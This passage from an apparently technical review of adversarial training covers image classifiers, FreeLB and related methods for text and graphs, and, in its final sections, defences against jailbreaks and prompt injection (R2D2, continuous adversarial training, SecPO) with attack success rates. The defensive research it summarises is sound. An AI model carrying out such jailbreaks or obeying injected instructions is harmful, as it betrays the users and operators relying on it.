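Gupta and colleagues first tested a fully trained Wide ResNet, which had been adversarially trained, on adversarial examples made from its earlier versions. It classified examples from the first epochs about as accurately as clean images. The examples became much stronger around the first cut in the learning rate, after which the weights changed little. They conclude that early adversarial examples contribute little to the final model. The test doesn't quite establish that, since an example can stop fooling a model because the model learned something useful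 from it.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained on clean images, switched to ten-step PGD examples at various epochs, and compared the results with a baseline trained adversarially from the start. Switching at an epoch between 55 and 85 matched or improved on that baseline's clean and robust accuracy. Switching after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 lowered both, so a defender can't simply take a fully trained ordinary model and finish it with a few adversarial epochs.

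The main benefit is faster training, by up to a factor of 2.5 according to Gupta and colleagues. On their hardware, 155 epochs took 14.7 hours with attacks and 2.2 hours without, so a run that starts the attacks at epoch 85 would take about 8 hours.

Pang and colleagues found almost no effect on accuracy when they raised the budget gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs. Weak early attacks therefore seem safe, but there is little evidence that they improve robustness.

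### Whether stronger training attacks help

Stopping a training attack early would always reduce robustness if stronger attacks always produced more robust models. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2019) tested whether they do on CIFAR-10. A model trained on seven-step PGD with steps of 2/255 had 47.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 88.0% clean accuracy. A model trained on a weaker attack, two-step PGD with steps of 8/255, had 46.2% and 88.2%.

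Other results limit how far this generalises. Qin and colleagues found that two-step training failed, and de Jorge and colleagues found it unreliable. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 20 changed robust accuracy by between −7.3 and +0.5 points, depending on the training strategy. With five steps, two strategies had almost no robustness left, while the better ones lost little. Wang, Ma and colleagues found hardly any difference between 10 and 40 steps when each step was a sixth of the budget. Evidently, strengthening the attack has diminishing returns only once the attack is strong enough to prevent collapse.

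Wang and Zhang noticed that adversarially trained models have very small gradients and proposed instead that small gradients are what matters. Their method attacks each image with one step towards the most likely wrong class and shifts some of the correct label's probability to other classes. They report 63.7% accuracy under 100-step PGD, 16.5 points more than the seven-step model.

Croce and Hein tested two models they credit to Wang and Zhang (2019), presumably from this work. Their table also includes a later PGD-trained model by Rice, Wong and Kolter, who stopped the training run, rather than the attack, before robustness began to decline.

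| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Rice, Wong and Kolter | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |
| Ding and colleagues | 84.36% | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| Wang and Zhang, first model | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |

The second model lost more than half of its reported robustness when attacked with a different loss and specific target classes. That attack left it with 29.73% accuracy, while one using the usual loss still left it with 69.62%. The usual attack had failed mostly because the model's gradients were small. Rice, Wong and Kolter's model was 9 points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' model, although both were trained on final iterates. That difference is several times larger than any effect of stopping the attack early in the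 retest by Pang and colleagues.

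## Training language models on every step of the attack

Every-step training has been more successful with text than with images, partly because the people using it on text wanted to improve accuracy rather than security. Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on clean inputs, but it often raises a language model's. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) therefore used every-step training to make language models more accurate on ordinary text.

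### Why researchers perturb embeddings

PGD can change an image's pixels by small amounts, but an attacker can't change words this way. The attacker has to replace one word with another, and it's hard to check automatically that the sentence still means the same thing. But a language model first turns each word or word fragment into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds of numbers. These numbers can change by any amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels.

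The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any real words. Zhu and colleagues accept this because they want the training effect and don't need adversarial sentences. They also argue that an attacker who can change embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only edit text. That is true only if the allowed perturbation is large enough to reach the embeddings of the substitute words.

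FreeLB limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation over the whole sentence to ε, and each step moves the perturbation a distance α in the direction of the gradient.

### FreeLB line by line

Let $X$ be the embeddings of a sentence, $y$ its label and $K$ the number of steps. For each batch, FreeLB does the following:

1. Draw a random perturbation $\delta_0$. Each of its $N$ values is uniform between −ε and ε, divided by $\sqrt{N}$.
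2. Set a running total of weight gradients to zero.
3. Run the model on the perturbed embeddings. One backward pass gives both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the perturbation.
4. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to the total.
5. Move the perturbation by α along its own gradient, and shorten it if its length exceeds ε.
6. After $K$ rounds of steps 3 to 5, update the weights once with the total.

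The update therefore uses the average

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, X+\delta_t, y).$$

The sum stops at $\delta_{K-1}$, so the model never trains on the final iterate, $\delta_K$, although the last round still computes it. FreeLB therefore needs $K$ forward-backward passes per update, one fewer than final-step training with the same attack. Unlike Free training, it keeps the weights fixed during the attack, so all the iterates come from the same model.

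For RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Zhu and colleagues used $K = 3$, ε = 0.15 and α = 0.03. The random start has a typical length of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.087. In a space with so many dimensions, the gradient is almost perpendicular to the noise. If the gradient also keeps its direction, the perturbation's length after $t$ steps is about $\sqrt{0.087^2 + (0.03t)^2}$.

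| Perturbation | Contents | Approximate length | FreeLB trains on it? | Final-step training uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_0$ | noise only | 0.087 | yes | no |
| $\delta_1$ | noise and one step | 0.092 | yes | no |
| $\delta_2$ | noise and two steps | 0.105 | yes | no |
| $\delta_3$ | noise and three steps | 0.125 | no | yes |

A third of the examples here have only random noise added. $K$ is 2 for four of the eight GLUE tasks in the main list of settings, so half of their examples have only noise added and the other half have had one gradient step.

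Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass. If the dropout pattern changed at every step, each step would attack a slightly different network, so FreeLB keeps the same pattern for all $K$ passes.

### The case for averaging

Zhu and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t} L(\theta, X+\delta_t, y)\right],$$

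where $\mathcal{I}_t$ contains the perturbations within a distance $\alpha t$ of $\delta_0$ and no longer than ε. At $t = 0$ this set contains only $\delta_0$, so the first "maximum" is just the loss under random noise.

The FreeLB paper describes the method as training on a virtual batch $K$ times larger, hence the name, which is short for "free large-batch". This describes the gradient exactly, but the extra examples are versions of the same sentences with the same starting noise, so they can't add as much information as new sentences would.

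The argument that FreeLB improves generalization relies on a theorem by Sokolić and colleagues. If a learning method is invariant to $T$ transformations of its inputs, its generalization error (the gap between its error on training data and on new data) can be up to $\sqrt{T}$ times smaller. FreeLB trains on up to $K$ perturbations under different length limits, while PGD training uses one limit, so FreeLB might benefit more. With $K = 3$, the largest possible factor is about 1.7.

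This assumes that training makes the model invariant and that the $K$ perturbations count as different transformations. The second assumption looks doubtful for the RTE settings, where the three perturbations have similar lengths (58%, 61% and 70% of the budget). The comparison with PGD is also open to objection, because a model that is invariant to every perturbation up to length ε is also invariant to the shorter ones, so a single large limit already includes the smaller limits. The theorem makes FreeLB's advantage plausible but doesn't establish it.

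### Results on GLUE

GLUE is a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. On its official test server, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base, a pretrained language model, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8.

The closest test of every-step against final-step training compares FreeLB with PGD and Free training on RoBERTa-large, using the same step size and number of steps. Zhu and colleagues report that FreeLB was consistently better than both, though some of the gaps were tiny. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, FreeLB's median accuracy over five runs was 92.60%, and the other two methods had 92.49% and 92.48%. One of the five PGD runs on a sentence-similarity task failed to converge, as did one of the five Free runs on RTE.

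PGD and FreeLB still differ when they take the same number of steps. PGD trains on a longer perturbation than any that FreeLB uses, and it might have done better with a smaller step. Zhu and colleagues list the best step size, budget and number of steps for FreeLB on each task, and they used the same step size and number of steps for the other methods.

They also compared FreeLB with YOPO, which likewise averages weight gradients over several perturbations but adds low-compute steps through the first part of the network. The scores are medians of five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the MRPC task is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases.

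| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.61 (1.67) | 67.57 (1.30) | 90.69 (0.54) |
| FreeLB, new dropout each step | 87.14 (1.29) | 69.31 (1.16) | 90.93 (0.66) |
| FreeLB | 88.13 (1.21) | 71.12 (0.90) | 91.42 (0.72) |
| YOPO, two cheap steps per full pass | 87.05 (1.36) | 70.40 (0.91) | 90.44 (0.62) |
| YOPO, three cheap steps per full pass | 87.05 (0.20) | 69.91 (1.16) | 90.69 (0.37) |

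FreeLB's gain over ordinary fine-tuning on CoLA is much larger than the spread between runs, and the gain on RTE probably is too. Its lead over YOPO is about one standard deviation, which isn't much with five runs. Reusing the dropout pattern accounts for roughly 40% of FreeLB's gain on RTE, half on CoLA and two-thirds on MRPC.

In this comparison, both methods could move the perturbation the same total distance. On five other tasks, Zhu and colleagues let YOPO move it further, and the gap mostly shrank to between 0.02 and 0.1 points. They suggest that the extra distance helped YOPO. But most of those tasks also have far more training data, which leaves less room for any method to help.

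### Worst-case loss near each sentence

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether FreeLB makes models more robust in embedding space. They took sentences that all three models classified correctly and ran 2,000 steps of PGD on each one to find the largest rise in loss within a small radius. The table gives medians, with losses in units of 0.0001 for RTE and CoLA and 0.001 for MRPC. The last column is the median loss under attack divided by the median clean loss.

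| Task | Training | Score | Clean loss | Largest rise in loss | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary | 86.69 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| | PGD | 87.41 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| | FreeLB | 89.21 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 69.91 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| | PGD | 70.84 | 436.1 | 128.2 | 1.3 |
| | FreeLB | 71.40 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| MRPC | Ordinary | 91.67 | 1.9 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
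| | PGD | 91.17 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| | FreeLB | 91.17 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

FreeLB has the smallest rise in loss on every task, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that it is more robust. On CoLA, the PGD model's rise is strangely large, at about 90 times FreeLB's. Its clean loss was also about 60 times higher, although it scored nearly as well. It typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 96%, while the other models gave it more than 99.9%.

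That difference in confidence matters because a nearly certain model's loss is close to the probability it gives to wrong answers. The last column therefore shows how many times the attack multiplied that probability. By this measure, FreeLB and PGD are almost equal on RTE, FreeLB is slightly ahead on CoLA, and PGD is slightly ahead on MRPC. Both do better than ordinary fine-tuning on all three tasks.

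Medians also don't show the sentences on which a model fails badly, which matter most for security. Zhu and colleagues chose the radius for each sentence so that one reference model would still classify it correctly under attack. On RTE, each model had large failures within the radius that was safe for the other. With FreeLB as the reference, the standard deviation of the rise was 0.16 for FreeLB and 1.01 for PGD. With PGD as the reference, it was 1.11 for FreeLB and 0.18 for PGD.

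The scores in this test are also close. FreeLB's 1.8-point lead over PGD on RTE amounts to about five answers, because the development set has fewer than 300 sentence pairs. On MRPC, the two methods tied, half a point below ordinary fine-tuning.

### Tests with real word substitutions

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested how well these methods defend against attacks. They fine-tuned BERT with different defences and ran three attacks that replace words with near-synonyms, on news articles (AGNEWS) and film reviews (IMDB). The attacks could change up to 30% of the words in a news article and 10% in a review. They measured each accuracy under attack on 1,000 test texts.

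| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNEWS | Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| | PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| | FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| | FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| | PGD | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
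| | FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| | FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

Models trained with FreeLB were more robust than those trained with PGD in all six tests, by 0.7 to 6.8 points, with about the same clean accuracy. FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' version, did far better in five of the six. It removes the limit on the perturbation's length and takes more steps, 30 on AGNEWS and 10 on IMDB.

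FreeLB and FreeLB++ both average over steps, so the gain from one to the other is not evidence that every-step training helps. Li and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget for FreeLB and PGD on AGNEWS, which shows how much of the gain comes from perturbation size.

| Budget in training | PGD, under TextFooler | FreeLB, under TextFooler | PGD, under BERT-Attack | FreeLB, under BERT-Attack |
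|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 36.1% | 45.1% | 40.0% |
| No limit | 45.2% | 45.8% | 45.3% | 42.5% |

At the smallest perturbation limit, FreeLB's accuracy is 9 points higher than PGD's under TextFooler and 12 points higher under BERT-Attack. At the middle limit, PGD leads by 7.5 and 5 points, respectively. With no limit, the two are nearly tied under TextFooler, and PGD is almost 3 points ahead under BERT-Attack. Removing the limit raised PGD's accuracy under TextFooler by 23 points, more than it raised FreeLB's. Larger perturbations evidently account for most of the improvement, and PGD, which trains only on the final step, benefits from them too.

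A budget of 0.01 was presumably too small to reach the embeddings of many substitute words. If so, the attacker used in training was weaker than a real one, despite the argument that changing embeddings gives an attacker more power.

Li and colleagues also tried different numbers of steps without limiting the size of the perturbation. Accuracy under attack was highest with 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB. FreeLB averages over all steps, including early ones where the perturbation is still small, so it plausibly needs more steps to train on perturbations of a size comparable to PGD's. FreeLB takes slightly fewer passes per update than PGD when both use the same number of steps, but with these best settings it takes 30 and PGD takes 11.

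### Graphs and later text tasks

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, applied the same idea to neural networks that work on graphs, such as graphs of products that people buy together. Their method, FLAG, perturbs the numbers that describe each node but not the connections between nodes. It starts from random noise and averages the weight gradients at three successive perturbations. Only the number and length of the steps limit the perturbation's size. Like FreeLB, FLAG does not train on the final iterate.

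Kong and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. The scores below are for node classification, link prediction and molecule classification, each with its own metric.

| Training | Products | Drug interactions | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.45 ± 0.59 | 53.90 ± 4.74 | 75.58 ± 1.40 |
| PGD, 8 steps | 80.96 ± 0.41 | 62.02 ± 6.56 | 76.14 ± 1.62 |
| Free, 8 steps | 79.42 ± 0.84 | 58.61 ± 6.0 | 74.93 ± 1.29 |
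| FLAG, 3 steps | 81.76 ± 0.45 | 63.31 ± 6.06 | 76.54 ± 1.14 |

FLAG has the highest average each time, with fewer steps than PGD. Only its lead on the product network is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. That lead may not come from averaging over steps, because FLAG can also use bigger perturbations on unlabelled nodes, which Kong and colleagues found especially helpful on that network. They credit the wider range of perturbation sizes, but they didn't test training on only the last point of FLAG's own attack.

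FLAG doesn't always help. On a protein network, it lowered node classification scores by about one point for two of the four architectures tested.

Kong and colleagues also suggest why adversarial training improves clean accuracy on some data and reduces it on other data. Words and many node features are discrete, so small perturbations give them values that real inputs never have. Pixel values are closer to continuous, so a perturbed image can look like a different real one. To test this explanation, they added random noise to the discrete features of a small citation network. FGSM training improved clean accuracy without the noise but began to reduce it as they added more. They concede that they have no theory for this, but it would explain why researchers have been much more satisfied with every-step training on text than on images.

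Researchers still use FreeLB. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) includes a three-step version as a baseline. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) tried FreeLB in a contest where models had to judge whether arguments were logically valid, regardless of how believable their conclusions were.

On the English subtask with irrelevant premises, Shaikh and colleagues' system scored 57.53 with FreeLB. It got the same score when they replaced FreeLB with a penalty on differences between the model's outputs for a simple argument and a reworded copy. Both versions had 99.47% accuracy on validity, and the contest score drops steeply after even one mistake, so the tie is weak evidence about small differences between the methods. They left FreeLB out of their final system because it wasn't part of their best results, and they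 add that it needs more computation. With the penalty and a larger network, they reached a perfect score.

### Keeping attacks between weight updates

Chatbots and other generative models are harder to train on attacks. The attacks here are *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to help with something harmful, and finding one automatically can take a very long time. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that GCG, a strong automated attack, takes 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters.

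The R2D2 defence keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. Before each weight update, it picks eight at random and runs the attack on them for five more steps against the current model. R2D2 then trains the model to refuse those prompts, and on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. Every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

A prompt comes up about once every 22 updates, so the attack on it continues against a model that has changed many times. R2D2 is therefore more like the image methods that carry a perturbation from one epoch to the next than like FreeLB. The model trains on unfinished attacks because finishing them would take too much compute. Running GCG from scratch on 8 prompts for each of the 500 updates would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the whole R2D2 run.

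GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two versions of Llama 2, the most robust of the other models against this attack. R2D2 made the model more robust to every attack Mazeika and colleagues tried, but helped less against attacks unlike GCG. The model scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, while a standard model built on the same base scored 6.5. The researchers describe this as preserving general performance, which seems a little generous. They didn't compare training on the pool with training on fresh attacks, so the results show that unfinished attacks can be useful, but not how much robustness is lost by using the pool.

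Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used both persistent and fresh attacks for a different purpose. They split the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple pieces to find out what each one does. Removing a piece that isn't needed to process a given text should leave the output unchanged, so during training an adversary chooses how much of each supposedly unneeded piece to remove, trying to change the output as much as possible.

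The adversary keeps its choices from one batch to the next and improves them with three gradient steps per batch. The first two steps only strengthen the attack, and the third shares its computation with the weight update. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new attack on every batch and run it for more steps. They explain that reusing the attack across batches takes less compute but is "not principled", because training might trap the adversary in a local extremum, where it could no longer find the real weaknesses.

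At the end of training, the persistent attack changed the output by 0.57 on a measure of divergence where zero means no change, and the fresh attack changed it by 0.93. The whole gap can't be due to persistence, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. The fresh attack did more damage even though it had to use the same removals for every text in a batch, which should have made it weaker.

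Longer attacks caused far more divergence. In a separate test, it was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.26 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement here, since a strong enough adversary can combine many individually harmless bits of interference. That argument doesn't excuse a defense meant to stop real attackers.

### Current training for generative models

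Returning to embeddings also saves computation. *Continuous adversarial training* runs PGD on the embeddings of a harmful request and teaches the model to refuse the perturbed version. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) write the method's objective with a single worst perturbation for each request. This is final-step training, because the earlier steps are used only to find that perturbation.

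Fu and Wang also study why training on perturbed embeddings protects against jailbreaks made of real words. For linear models solving regression problems, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. This result fits with what Li and colleagues found for word substitutions, but it may not carry over to chatbots, which are much more complex. Fu and Wang then added a penalty that evens out how strongly the embedding layer stretches its inputs in different directions. In tests on six language models and six attacks, this gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

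*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that combines embedding perturbations with some attacks on real text and takes about as long to run as training on embedding perturbations alone.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) searched for strong text attacks during training to defend against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. For each training example, they tried up to 240 injections and trained the model on the strongest one. This cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with an earlier defence that trained on simple, fixed injections. A new training loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

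In a test of AI agents, attackers who had 800 attempts at each task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks with both changes in place, compared with 78.8% under the earlier defence. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks run without attacks. The search produces many weaker injections along the way, but the training uses only the best one. The researchers also released the injections they found, so that other defenders can train on them without running the search themselves.
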